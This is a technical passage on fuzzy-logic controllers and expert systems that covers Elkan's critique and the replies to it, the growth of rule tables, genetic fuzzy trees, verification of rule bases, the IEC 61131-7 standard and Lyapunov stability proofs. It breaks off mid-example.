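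If strength of evidence means probability, he is wrong. Two things can't both be true with a higher probability than one of them alone, and Elkan's own article gives the limits:

$$\max\{0,\ P(A) + P(B) - 1\} \le P(A \wedge B) \le \min\{P(A), P(B)\}.$$

With Elkan's numbers, the probability that the melon is red inside and green outside lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Dubois, Prade and Smets raise the same objection. Elkan doesn't contradict himself, because he says that strength of evidence may or may not be a probability. But his example then needs some other notion of evidence, and he doesn't supply one.

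His intuition makes more sense if the colours are clues instead of parts of a definition. Suppose a melon is as likely to be a watermelon as not. One clue turns up twice as often with watermelons as with other melons, and another turns up four times as often. The first clue alone raises the probability of a watermelon to 2/3, and the second alone raises it to 4/5. If the clues are independent within each kind of melon, together they give odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.89. Taking the smaller or the larger of the two probabilities gives at most 4/5. Oscar Garcia, of George Washington University, makes the related point that a single rule requiring both colours calls for a cautious answer, limited by the weaker match, whereas two rules that each point to a watermelon are separate arguments for it.

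Ronald Yager, of Iona College, accepts the challenge and offers a fuzzy solution. He and a colleague had defined operators called uninorms, which have a neutral value. Two inputs above the neutral value reinforce each other upwards, and two below it reinforce each other downwards. A standard example, with neutral value 0.5, is

$$R(a, b) = \frac{ab}{ab + (1 - a)(1 - b)}.$$

For 2/3 and 4/5 this gives 0.89, the same as before, because the formula is the probability calculation for independent clues and even starting odds. The operator works here because those assumptions hold. If both clues came from one faulty sensor, or if watermelons were rare, the result would be far too high. An engineer who uses the operator needs to justify the same assumptions as someone who uses probability explicitly.

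Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, of the University of Western Australia, give another example. A plane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. If "John Doe is alive" gets the degree 0.5, so do "John Doe is dead" and "John Doe is both dead and alive", although the last statement is impossible and should get 0.

Dubois, Prade and Smets blame mistakes of this kind on confusing degrees of truth with uncertainty. Zadeh's three formulas are for matters of degree, such as "tall", whereas the 0.5 for "alive" describes ignorance about a yes-or-no fact. They recommend handling such ignorance with possibility theory, a related theory in which the degree of a compound statement cannot always be calculated from the degrees of its parts. Elkan doubts that the line is always so clear. He suggests that the degree to which 1.80 metres is "tall" might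 just be the probability that somebody would call a person of that height tall. He may be right about the philosophy, but the distinction is usually easy to apply in engineering, where high pressure is a matter of degree and a burst pipe is a yes-or-no fact.

Evidence from practice in 1993 seemed to support Elkan. He searched two databases with more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and, going by the abstracts, found no report of an expert system in use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. At a 1993 conference on applications of artificial intelligence, three of the 16 deployed systems used fuzzy logic, but all three used it to assign inputs to fuzzy sets and drew conclusions by other methods.

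Elkan's critics offered counterexamples, chiefly CADIAG-2, a large medical system that used fuzzy sets in diagnosis. Elkan called this work impressive but replied that the published papers described it only as undergoing clinical trials. He found similar problems with the others. One was a programming language, another a development environment, and a system for trading securities had only been tested. Nader Vadiee and Mohammad Jamshidi, of the University of New Mexico, objected that companies kept much of their work on fuzzy expert systems secret, which is a fair criticism of any search based on published abstracts. Elkan's search is also more than thirty years old, so it can't settle how many such systems exist now.

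The narrower claim, that no fixed formula can combine uncertain evidence correctly in every case, is much easier to defend. Even Zadeh concedes most of it. He writes that control mainly involves imprecision, while expert systems in general involve both imprecision and uncertainty, and that fuzzy logic solves only some of the problems of uncertain rules. B. Chandrasekaran, of Ohio State University, reports from his own work on medical diagnosis that experts combined the same strengths of evidence differently for different diseases, so his group wrote separate combining rules for each context. He also recalls an experiment in which researchers made MYCIN's numerical strengths of evidence much coarser and found that it solved the cases as well as before. The details of the arithmetic made little difference because MYCIN's medical knowledge was usually strong enough to decide the case. They matter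 more when the evidence is weak and a mistake would be serious.

For example, suppose a gas detector's readings put the probability of a leak at 0.05, and ignoring a real leak would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary shutdown. The expected cost of carrying on is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times the cost of shutting down, so the plant should shut down completely. If an engineer instead feeds 0.05 into a fuzzy rule as the degree to which "there is a leak" holds, the rule barely affects the command. The engineer could fix this with a membership function for "dangerous probability of a leak" that reaches 1 at 0.01, where the two costs are equal. But the probability calculation already determines the decision in that case, and it would be simpler to use it directly.

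### Why controllers worked anyway

Elkan's explanation for the success of fuzzy controllers is that they avoid almost everything he objects to. He finds five features that nearly all the deployed ones shared:

1. They had fewer than 100 rules.
2. No rule used another rule's conclusion as a condition, so there was no chain of reasoning.
3. The rules linked sensor readings directly to actuator settings, without a deeper model of why the plant behaved as it did.
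4. Engineers or learning programs tuned the numbers in the rules and membership functions.
5. They used fuzzy operators, typically the minimum and maximum.

He considers the first four essential and the fifth replaceable. Together, the four make it possible to solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out what to change inside a system when you only know how well the whole system performed. With few rules and no chaining between them, an engineer can usually trace a bad command to a rule. Small changes to the numbers cause small changes in behaviour, and a running plant provides plenty of observations for tuning. Assilian found the faults in his steam-engine rules under these conditions.

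The replies challenge this list in two ways. Berenji credits fuzziness for the small number of rules, since each fuzzy set covers a wide range of values and the controller interpolates between neighbouring rules. He also names more elaborate systems, including a helicopter controller developed by Sugeno and others, and says that newer controllers of this kind used the results of one level of rules in the next. Elkan accepts that interpolation is useful, but he doubts that it could cut the knowledge needed for a complicated task by more than a factor of ten compared with other approaches. Other kinds of rules with adjustable numbers can also interpolate.

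Mamdani thinks there was never a paradox to explain. He argues that a successful application doesn't prove the theory that inspired it, any more than working logic circuits prove that Boole described human thought correctly. In his view, fuzzy control succeeded because an engineer can reshape the controller's response in one region while leaving distant regions alone, whereas changing a gain in a PID controller affects its response everywhere. Elkan agrees that applications don't validate theories but, unlike Mamdani, expects fuzzy controllers for harder tasks to run into the same problems of size and consistency as other expert systems.

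Elkan's list is useful to someone choosing a method because it describes the kind of systems behind fuzzy control's good record. The success of a cement kiln controller with 13 rules is little evidence that a proposed controller with 2,000 rules in several layers will work.

### Too many inputs

A full rule table has an entry for every combination of fuzzy sets. With $k$ sets for each of $n$ inputs, it needs

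$$k^n$$

rules. The pendulum controller had seven sets for each of two inputs, hence 49 rules. A third input would raise the number to 343, and six inputs would require 117,649.

A computer can handle this many rules easily. If the membership functions overlap as they do in the pendulum controller, each input belongs to at most two sets, so at most $2^6 = 64$ of the 117,649 rules are active at once. The bottleneck is the expert, who would need about 1,960 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to spend one minute on each rule. The expert's attention would almost certainly decline over that time. Many of the combinations might also never have occurred on a real plant, so the expert would have to guess the rules for them.

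Designers often avoid the full table by writing rules that mention only some of the inputs. The rule "If the oxygen is very low, reduce the fuel" covers every combination of the other readings. A kiln controller can therefore manage with a few dozen rules, although a full table for nine measurements with just three sets each would have 19,683. But if an omitted input does matter to a rule, the rule will be wrong for some of the combinations it covers, and its author may never have considered them.

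Advocates of fuzzy systems sometimes answer worries about complicated plants by citing universal-approximation theorems, as George Klir and Bo Yuan do in their reply to Elkan. Roughly, these theorems show that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a fuzzy system whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the function everywhere in that range. So if a good continuous control law exists, some set of fuzzy rules approximates it as closely as desired.

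The theorem puts no useful limit on the number of rules. If seven sets per input are too coarse, halving the distance between their centres takes 13 sets. The table then grows from 49 to 169 rules with two inputs, which is still manageable, but from 117,649 to 4,826,809 with six. Elkan makes this objection in his rejoinder, and adds that polynomials and neural networks are universal approximators too, so the property is no reason to prefer fuzzy rules to them. The theorem also assumes that the function to be approximated is given, but the engineer's difficulty is usually that nobody knows what it is.

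### Genetic fuzzy trees

If the right command depends on the inputs in a simple enough way, a designer can replace one large table with several small ones. A genetic fuzzy tree does this by connecting small fuzzy systems in layers. Each system combines a few inputs into one number and passes it to a system in the next layer. The last system produces the command.

The simplest version combines two values at a time. Six inputs form three pairs, which three small systems reduce to three numbers. A fourth system combines two of these, and a fifth combines the result with the remaining one. Each needs a table of 49 rules if every value has seven sets, so the whole tree has 5 × 49 = 245 rules. In general, a tree of this kind needs $(n - 1)k^2$ rules:

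| Inputs | Full table | Tree of two-input systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 49 |
| 3 | 343 | 98 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 147 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 245 |
| 10 | 282,475,249 | 441 |

Real trees can save as much as this, and one for a turbofan engine has 411 rules where a full table would have 1,594,323.

However, each small system reduces several readings to one number, and the layers above it can't recover the lost information. Suppose the pendulum controller gets a third input, the reliability of its error-rate sensor. The command should be the error plus the error rate when the sensor is reliable, and the error alone when the sensor has failed. A tree might combine the error and the error rate first, then take the reliability into account. An error of 0.5 with a rate of -0.2 and an error of 0.3 with a rate of 0 would both enter the second layer as 0.3. If the sensor had failed, the correct commands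 would be 0.5 and 0.3, but the second layer would produce the same command in both cases.

Adding rules to the second layer wouldn't help, because the first system would have to give a different number for every pair of readings, and no continuous function of two inputs can do that. The designer has to change the tree. If the first system combines the error rate with the sensor's reliability, it can pass on the rate when the sensor works and 0 when it doesn't. The second can then add the error, and the tree gives the right command in both cases. The designer can also send the same reading to several small systems, though this takes more rules. Either way, the layout of the tree is a claim about which inputs interact, and a reviewer should ask for evidence for it, as for the rules.

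The "genetic" in the name refers to the genetic algorithm that sets the rules and membership functions, scoring each candidate tree by how well it performs in a simulation. Because the search needs only this overall score, it avoids the credit assignment problem that Elkan expected larger fuzzy systems to face. However, it requires many simulated runs, and it will favor trees that score well because of a mistake in the simulator or the scoring.

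Layers also make the rules harder to read. A person can judge the rule "if the closing speed is high and the range is short, turn away" because both inputs are familiar. The rule "if the output of system 3 is medium, turn away" is much harder to judge unless the designer has given that output a clear meaning and prevented the search from changing it. An intermediate value of 0 might mean that all the active rules output 0, or that rules with opposite outputs cancelled each other out.

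The best-known genetic fuzzy tree, ALPHA, flew simulated fighter aircraft. Its developers reported in 2016 that Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel and experienced instructor, could not shoot down ALPHA's aircraft and repeatedly lost to them. Air combat has many more inputs than a kiln, but a designer can divide it into decisions that pilots would recognize, such as when to fire and how to evade a missile. The result is good evidence that a tree can handle a fast task that a single rule table could not, but weaker evidence that it could safely fly a real aircraft. Lee worked with the developers, the fights took place in a simulator, and the wins are little evidence of how the program would behave with a damaged sensor or an unidentified aircraft that turned out to be friendly.

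### Knowledge that the rules lack

If two states of the plant produce the same readings but need opposite commands, any fixed rule base will be wrong in at least one of them. The simplified kiln table had this problem with falling torque, which could mean either a cooling burning zone or melted material. Adding rules or using finer fuzzy sets can't separate two states with the same readings.

Another sensor or a memory of earlier readings might distinguish melting from cooling. Elkan observes that most fuzzy controllers have no memory. Many do receive a rate of change, which is a very short memory. If melting makes the torque fall faster than cooling does, a kiln controller that kept the last hour of readings might tell the two apart. But the extra inputs would make the rule table larger.

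Elkan also calls rule-based systems brittle, because a missing piece of knowledge can leave them without an answer or lead them to a wrong one. Vadiee and Jamshidi reply that fuzzy systems avoid this problem because they interpolate. In the pendulum calculation, which gave an output of 0.30, suppose the rule for a positive medium error and a zero error rate is missing. The other three active rules still produce an output of 0.21. The controller still pushes in the right direction, which supports Vadiee and Jamshidi, but it pushes about a third less hard than it should, and nothing in the output shows that a rule is missing.

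Interpolation also depends on the plant behaving similarly between the conditions the rules describe, and it can't be relied on outside them. In the pendulum controller, an error of 1 corresponds to a lean of about 7 degrees. Designers commonly extend the outermost fuzzy sets so that any larger error still counts as "big". A rod leaning at 40 degrees then gets the same command as one leaning at 7, provided the error rate is the same. That command may be sensible, but no expert has confirmed that it suits a 40-degree lean.

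This matters most in emergencies. An operator with twenty years of experience at a well-run plant may never have seen one, having spent nearly all that time within a narrow range of normal conditions. Christian Freksa of the University of Hamburg, who was sympathetic to fuzzy logic, noted that its successes came mainly from closed, well-defined domains such as control. During an accident, a plant can stop being a closed, well-defined domain because pipes break, instruments fail together, and people do things that nobody planned for.

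Even when experts know what to do, they may be unable to explain it. Vadiee and Jamshidi admit that a few simple rules can't capture the deep knowledge of power system stability held by an operator who has worked at an electric power substation for twenty years. Zadeh mentions riding a bicycle as something people do by rules, "consciously or subconsciously", and it illustrates the difficulty well. To turn right at speed, a cyclist first steers slightly to the left so that the bicycle leans to the right. Most cyclists do this without knowing it, and many would confidently tell an interviewer that they just steer to the right. A controller built from that answer would make the bicycle fall over, even if the engineer had recorded the answer accurately.

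Elkan describes expert systems of his time as models of what experts believe and do, not of objective facts about the plant. That is a sensible way to build one, but the system inherits the experts' mistakes. Chandrasekaran goes further and argues that automated systems in many fields shouldn't imitate people at all. People's rough physical rules ("if we push this a little, that will move a moderate distance") work for a step or two, but over longer chains of reasoning the errors accumulate and the possibilities multiply, so physicists who need an answer do a proper calculation.

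Engineers can avoid some of the limits of interviews by recording what operators do and deriving rules from the records, as Ruan's team partly did for the BR1 reactor. This can capture habits that the operators never mention. But the records contain only what the instruments measured. If an operator closes a valve because a pump sounds wrong, the log shows the valve closing but not the sound. A program deriving rules from that log has to attribute the action to some other reading that changed at the same time, and the controller will then close the valve whenever that reading changes.

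## Checking the rule base for gaps, contradictions and dead rules

Engineers can find several kinds of mistake in a set of rules before they have a model of the plant. Some situations may have no rule, two rules may contradict or repeat each other, and a chain of rules may lead back to its starting point. Software can do much of this checking, so engineers can easily repeat it after every change. The checks come from older expert systems, whose conditions were either true or false, so they need some adjustment for fuzzy rules, which can be partly true.

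### Gaps

A rule base is complete if at least one rule is active for every input the controller can receive. *Programmable Controllers* (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission's committee draft of a standard for programming fuzzy controllers, includes an incomplete rule base for a harbour crane that carries containers on cables. The controller reads the distance from the crane head to the target and the container's sway angle, then sets the motor power. Each input has five fuzzy sets, which makes 25 combinations, but the example has only six rules.

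Suppose the container is hanging straight down and the crane head is 7 yards from its target. That distance is partly "close" and partly "medium", but no rule covers either one with a sway angle of zero. All the weights in the weighted average are zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined. The program still has to send a command to the motor. The draft lets the programmer choose either a fixed default value or "no change", which repeats the last command. The crane program uses a default of 0.

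If the container hangs straight throughout the approach, the motor gets 12 kilowatts at any distance above 10 yards. Only one rule is active there, so the weighted average equals that rule's conclusion. This is true even at 10.1 yards, where the rule holds to a degree below 0.01. At 10 yards the rule becomes inactive and the power drops to 0. With "no change" instead of the default, the same six rules would keep the motor at 12 kilowatts until the crane was less than 5 yards from the target. The output would then depend on past inputs as well as present ones.

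The rule base has a worse gap on the other side of the target. Once the crane head has overshot by 5 yards or more, the distance belongs only to the set "too far", which no rule uses. The motor therefore gets no power, and nothing brings the crane back. The example illustrates a programming language and was probably never meant to run a crane, but a reviewer could easily miss this gap because each of the six rules looks sensible.

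Even a full table can have gaps if the fuzzy sets don't overlap. If "warm" ends at 22.5 degrees and "hot" starts at 23, no rule that uses temperature is active at 22.7. Automatic tuning can create such a gap by moving two curves apart. Designers therefore often require every input to belong to at least one set to a minimum degree, such as 0.5. Sala, of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, expresses the completeness of a rule base as a numeric index. Any minimum for whole rules must depend on how "and" is calculated. When both of the pendulum's inputs lie halfway between two sets, its active rules hold to degree 0.5 if "and" takes the smaller degree, but only to 0.25 if it multiplies the two.

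### Contradictions

Two ordinary rules contradict each other if their conditions can both be true and their conclusions can't. With fuzzy rules, both the conditions and the conclusions can overlap partly, so a contradiction has a degree. A simple way to measure it is

$$c = h(A_1, A_2) \times \bigl(1 - h(B_1, B_2)\bigr),$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the conditions, $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the conclusions, and $h$ is the highest degree to which any one value belongs to both sets. Two rules with the same condition and entirely separate conclusions score 1. Two neighbouring pendulum rules, one for a small error and one for a medium error, score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is harmless, since interpolation depends on neighbouring rules having somewhat different conclusions. *Detection of defects in a fuzzy knowledge base* (1999) likewise introduces a degree of conflict and a degree of redundancy, to help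 engineers find suspicious sets of rules.

Interpolation is dangerous when the average of two good actions is a bad one. *Radial Fuzzy Systems* (Coufal, 2015) gives the example of a car with two rules for an obstacle directly ahead, one to go left and one to go right. Either rule alone would save the car, but together they produce an output shape with a peak on each side and a centre of mass that points straight at the obstacle. If the program took the leftmost peak instead, the car would swerve left, and a test drive would not reveal the contradiction.

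Dubois, Prade and Ughetto (1997), in *Checking the coherence and redundancy of fuzzy knowledge bases*, developed tests for contradictions of this kind. They distinguish two ways of reading a fuzzy rule. Mamdani rules are usually read as examples of acceptable outputs, so "go left" and "go right" add two options. The other reading treats each rule as a constraint that excludes outputs outside its conclusion. According to Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, a set of constraints is coherent if every allowed input has at least one output fully compatible with all the rules. The car's rules fail this test because one fully accepts only angles 20 to 40 degrees to the left, and the other only angles 20 to 40 degrees to the right.

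Dubois and colleagues show that only rules read as constraints can fail a coherence test. A Mamdani rule base therefore always passes, so passing provides no evidence that its rules are coherent. An engineer could read the rules as constraints just for the check, but that can reject good controllers. In one version of this reading, the output must belong to a rule's conclusion at least to the degree that the rule's condition holds. With "and" taken as the smaller degree, a pendulum error of 0.5 and an error rate of -0.2 lead one rule to require an output between -0.17 and 0.17 and another to require at least 0.47. No output satisfies both, although the controller's actual output of about 0.3 is reasonable. If a Mamdani rule base fails the test when read this way, the engineer has reason to recheck the rules, but the failure doesn't prove that they are wrong.

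Viaene, Wets and Vanthienen (2000), in *A synthesis of fuzzy rule-based system verification*, bring together methods that extend the older checks to fuzzy rules without needing a representative set of inputs. A related paper, *An eclectic quadrant of rule based system verification*, divides such methods into static and dynamic ones and finds their results hard to reconcile because most are necessary or sufficient conditions. A faulty rule base can meet a condition that is only necessary for consistency, while a sound one can fail a condition that is only sufficient. A report that a rule base "passed the consistency check" therefore means little until the reviewer knows which kind of condition the check used.

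### Redundant, circular and dead rules

A rule is redundant if the others already cover it. It may be an exact duplicate or a narrower version of another rule, such as "if the pressure is high and rising, open the valve" alongside "if the pressure is high, open the valve". In ordinary logic the narrower rule has no effect. In a fuzzy controller it has no effect if the program keeps only the larger degree when two rules share a conclusion, but it changes the output if the program adds the degrees. In the pendulum example, duplicating the rule that concludes ZE lowers the output from 0.30 to 0.23, because the total weight rises from 1 to 1.3. Redundancy can also be a sign of another mistake, such as a condition missing from the broader rule.

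Circular rules can occur only where some rules use the conclusions of others as conditions, as in layered systems. Suppose vibration suggests that a pump is worn, wear suggests a loose bearing, and a loose bearing suggests vibration. In ordinary logic, a program might follow this loop forever. In a fuzzy system, the result depends on the arithmetic. Say the vibration starts at degree 0.3 and each rule multiplies the degree by 0.9. If the program keeps the larger of the original and returning degrees, the vibration stays at 0.3. If it adds the returning degree to the original 0.3 each time, the total reaches 1 after seven passes, and the program rates a faint vibration as certain without any new measurement.

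A dead rule can never affect the output. Its condition may be impossible, or no other rule or actuator may use its conclusion. The crane program has a rule that sets the power to "positive big", but it defines only "positive medium" and "positive high". A good compiler would reject this rule, but others might ignore it. Some rules are dead only because their conditions are physically impossible, such as a rule for high pressure in an empty, open tank. A failed sensor can still trigger these rules, so an engineer should consider what they would do before dismissing them as harmless.

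### Checking rules with fuzzy Petri nets

When rules feed into other rules, engineers can check them with a Petri net, a diagram of circles and bars joined by arrows. Each circle, or place, represents a statement such as "the risk is high", and each bar, or transition, represents a rule. A token in a place means the statement holds. A rule can fire once all the places for its conditions contain tokens, and firing puts a token in the place for its conclusion. In a fuzzy Petri net, each statement also has a degree of truth, and each rule has a certainty factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the rule's author believes it. The conclusion's degree is the smallest degree among the conditions multiplied by the certainty factor.

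A program finds structural faults by building a reachability graph, which shows step by step which places receive tokens. A place or transition missing from the graph indicates a gap or a dead rule, and a loop indicates circular rules. Tokens in two places that describe different states of the same property, such as low and high risk, may indicate a contradiction.

Kouzehgar, Badamchizadeh and Khanmohammadi (2013), in *Fuzzy Petri Nets for Human Behavior Verification and Validation*, used this method on ten rules about how students choose a professor. They started with tokens in all 18 input places. The graph revealed two rules with identical conditions, one concluding that the professor's power to attract students was medium and the other that it was low. After consulting students, they deleted the second rule. It is worth repeating the check after every repair, because this deletion left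 the tenth rule dead: it needs "low" as a condition, and no other rule concludes it.

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies the method to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It uses the severity of her illness and her mental condition, each rated from 0 to 10, to estimate the risk of physical harm. Six rules, several of which contain "or", determine the risk and the action.

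Their first step, normalisation, splits each "or" rule into separate rules. The rule for low risk becomes four, the rule for medium risk two and the rule for high risk three. The three rules that choose an action stay as they are, making 12 in all. The nine risk rules fill a complete table:

| Mental condition ↓ / Severity → | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | low risk | low risk | medium risk |
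| **Average** | low risk | medium risk | high risk |
| **Bad** | low risk | high risk | high risk |

Low risk leads to accepting the refusal, medium risk to trying again later, and high risk to trying again now.

The resulting net has 12 places and 12 transitions. Dyoub and Lisi put tokens in the places for low severity and good mental condition. One rule fires and puts a token in "low risk". Another rule then puts a token in "accept", and the graph ends. They conclude that the rule base is free of gaps, loops and redundancy.

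The conclusion is right, but this graph can't establish it, because only two of the 12 rules fire. Putting tokens in all six input places, as Kouzehgar and colleagues did, makes every rule fire. But it also marks all three risk levels at once, which looks like a contradiction even though no patient has both low and high severity. Starting separately from each of the nine input combinations is better, because each then leads to one risk level and one action, and every rule fires at least once.

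Those nine runs still leave out patients who fall between two sets. In the bottom row of the table, the risk jumps from low to high. If a patient's severity is halfway between low and medium and her mental condition is bad, "low risk" and "high risk" hold about equally. The robot's risk module uses the centroid, which would put the risk near the middle of the scale, so the robot would probably try again later. That may be a good decision, but no rule specifies it for a patient like her, so an expert should look at the case.

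### Settings that change the command

With the pendulum, the same rules gave different outputs under different methods of defuzzification. Such choices matter even more in a small valve controller from IEC's draft, which has four rules:

- If the temperature is cold and the pressure is low, open the inlet (100).
- If the temperature is cold and the pressure is high, close the valve (0), with a weight of 0.8.
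- If the temperature is hot and the pressure is low, close the valve (0).
- If the temperature is hot and the pressure is high, drain (-100).

At a temperature of 9 and a pressure of 65, "cold" and "low" each hold to degree 0.75, while "hot" and "high" each hold to degree 0.25. Using the smaller degree for "and", the four rules hold to degrees 0.75, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25. The draft's program keeps only the larger degree when two rules have the same conclusion, so "close" gets 0.25. The weighted average is

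$$\frac{0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-100)}{0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25} = 40.$$

With the product for "and", the same calculation gives 61.5. Adding the degrees of the two "close" rules changes the result again:

| Arithmetic for "and" | Rules with the same conclusion | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller degree | keep the larger | 40 |
| Smaller degree | add | 34.5 |
| Product | keep the larger | 61.5 |
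| Product | add | 51.9 |

If the program takes the conclusion with the highest degree instead of the weighted average, the command is 100 in all four cases.

The shape of the outermost sets matters when a measurement goes out of range. Under the draft's rule, any value beyond the last point of a membership function has the same degree as that point. If the pendulum's "positive big" is a ramp that ends at 1, any larger error still counts as "big". But if the designer adds one more point to make a full triangle that ends at 0, a rod leaning at 15 degrees has an error that belongs to no set. No rule is active, and with a default of 0 the controller stops pushing just when the rod is falling over. Some programs avoid this problem by first clipping the measurement to the edge of its range. But clipping turns an absurd reading from a broken thermometer into an ordinary "hot", so the program should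 also raise an alarm.

The output needs limits too. If its fuzzy sets are wider than a single value and the programmer sets no range, the draft defaults to the full range of the data type, which is -32,768 to 32,767 for a 16-bit integer. An output set whose membership stays at 1 beyond its last point could then have a centroid thousands of units away from any command the valve can execute.

### What IEC 61131-7 fixes

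The final standard, IEC 61131-7 (IEC, 2000), came out in August 2000. It gives manufacturers a common text format, so customers can move a fuzzy program from one make of industrial controller to another. The Standardization Administration of China's *Programmable controllers* (2008) is an identical Chinese edition.

The standard has three levels. Every conforming product must support the basic level, which uses the smaller degree for "and", the larger degree when rules share a conclusion, and a weighted average of single output values. The product must also let the programmer choose a default value or "no change" for when no rule is active. The extension level adds options, including other defuzzification methods, the product and sums. At the open level, manufacturers can add other features if they list them. A program that uses only the basic level should behave much the same on any conforming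 product.

Products can still differ slightly in the resolution with which they store degrees. The manufacturer's checklist includes this resolution, with whole numbers from 0 to 200 as one example. A product that uses that scale would probably round a rule's degree of 0.001 to zero, leaving a gap that doesn't exist on a more precise product.

The standard doesn't require the rules to be complete or consistent, and it doesn't specify which default is safe. It also allows other programs to change the rule weights and the points of the membership functions while the controller is running. The 1997 draft warns that these changes may put the points out of order. A check of the rule base covers only the weights and points in use at the time, so an engineer who uses this feature needs to set limits on the changes and check the rules over the full range they allow.

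### Complete, consistent and wrong

After their 12 rules passed the structural checks, Dyoub and Lisi compared them with a reference model intended to represent medical experts' judgement. The reference model had an input that the robot's rules lacked, the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. Under the reference model, if a patient refused her medicine and her present risk was low but the long-term consequences were medium or high, the robot should try again later. Under the original rules, it should accept her refusal. The omission was not visible in the original rules because they already covered every combination of their two inputs.

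Dyoub and Lisi added the missing input and rule, then tested the revised net on two cases. In the first, severity was high to degree 0.9 and mental condition was bad to degree 0.8. The degree of high risk was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the required 0.70. The second case required "try again later" to hold to a degree above 0.70, but they calculated only 0.64, which they took as a sign of errors in the rules.

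However, the requirement is wrong. In this case, reaching "try again later" takes two rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.80. Even if every input held to degree 1, the result could be at most 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. With the inputs given, it should be 0.51, but Dyoub and Lisi left out the second factor. Both factors also appear in the reference model, so that model can't meet its own requirement, which shows that reference models need checking too.

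If someone reverses the sign of every conclusion in the pendulum controller's table, all 49 combinations still have a rule, no two rules have the same conditions, and neighbouring conclusions are as close together as before. The reversed table passes every check that the original passes, including an SMT solver's search of every possible input for places where no rule is active. But the controller now pushes the rod in the direction it is already falling. To find this fault, an engineer has to use the equation of motion or test the controller on a real rod.

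## Proving how the controller behaves

An engineer can find the fault in the reversed pendulum table on paper by combining the controller's formulas with the equation of motion and trying to prove that the closed loop behaves properly. A proof covers every state in a stated range, including states nobody would think to test, but it is only as reliable as the equation and its other assumptions.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

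A plant is in equilibrium if it stays where it is until something disturbs it. For the pendulum, that means upright and motionless. Let $x$ be the plant's state measured from equilibrium, which for the pendulum consists of its angle and how fast the angle is changing. In the standard definition, as given by Sel, Koruturk and Sayar (2025), in *Estimation of Regions of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems via Coordinate-Transformed TS Models*, the equilibrium is stable if for every distance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that

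$$\|x(0)\| < \delta \implies \|x(t)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

An equilibrium is stable if the plant stays as close to it as you like, provided it starts close enough. If the plant also returns to the equilibrium over time, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. A pendulum's resting position can be stable even if the pendulum rocks slightly forever, but it is asymptotically stable only if the pendulum settles there.

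Neither property establishes how large a disturbance the plant can recover from. A pendulum that recovers from a lean of 0.1 degrees but falls over from 1 degree can still have both properties. The reviewer also needs to know the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the plant returns to equilibrium.

Engineers can rarely calculate this region exactly, because they would have to solve the equation of motion for every starting state. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a way around this in 1892. Think of a ball rolling in a bowl. Friction drains its energy, so the ball can't climb higher than its starting energy allows, whatever path it takes. A Lyapunov function $V$ plays the role of the energy. It is zero at equilibrium and positive at every other state in the range, and its rate of change,

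$$\dot V = \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_1}\dot x_1 + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_2}\dot x_2 + \dots,$$

is never positive. The equation of motion supplies $\dot x_1$, $\dot x_2$ and so on, so an engineer can calculate $\dot V$ at any state without solving the equation. If $\dot V \le 0$ throughout the range, the equilibrium is stable. If $\dot V < 0$ everywhere except at equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable.

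The function also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. The engineer picks a level $k$ such that every state with $V \le k$ lies inside the range where the conditions hold. A plant that starts in this set of states can't leave it, because $V$ would have to increase.

There is no general method for finding $V$. An engineer chooses a candidate and tests it. A failed test rules out only that candidate, since the plant may still be stable and a different function may prove it.

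### One matrix for every rule

For Takagi-Sugeno systems, the search for a Lyapunov function can be largely automatic. The engineer first describes the plant itself with fuzzy rules, such as "if the angle is small, the plant follows $\dot x = A_1 x$", where $A_1$ is a matrix. With $h_i(x)$ for the weight of rule $i$, the whole model is

$$\dot x = \sum_i h_i(x)\, A_i x, \qquad h_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i h_i(x) = 1.$$

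If the controller is fuzzy too, each matrix combines one rule of the plant model with one rule of the controller, so the number of matrices can grow with the square of the number of rules.

It is tempting to check each matrix separately, but that isn't enough. Take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \tfrac12 A_1 + \tfrac12 A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \\ 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

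The plant returns to equilibrium under either rule alone. But when both rules apply equally, the state $(1, 1)$ changes at the rate $(4, 4)$, so it moves away from equilibrium ever faster.

Tanaka and Sugeno proved in 1992 that the model is asymptotically stable if a single symmetric matrix $P$ satisfies

$$P \succ 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A_i^{\top} P + P A_i \prec 0 \quad \text{for every } i.$$

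Here $P \succ 0$ means that $x^{\top} P x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$, and $\prec 0$ means that the corresponding quantity is negative. The Lyapunov function is $V = x^{\top} P x$. Its rate of change is a weighted average of $x^{\top}(A_i^{\top} P + P A_i)x$ over $i$, and an average of negative numbers is negative whatever the weights. Because the unknown $P$ appears only linearly in these conditions, engineers call them linear matrix inequalities, and standard optimization software can solve them efficiently.

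Sel and colleagues work through the plant

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1^2 - 2x_1 - 2x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2^3 - x_2,$$

for $x_1$ between -1 and 1 and $x_2$ between -0.5 and 0.5. They rewrite it as

$$\dot x = \begin{pmatrix} -x_1 - 2 & -2 \\ 0 & x_2^2 - 1 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

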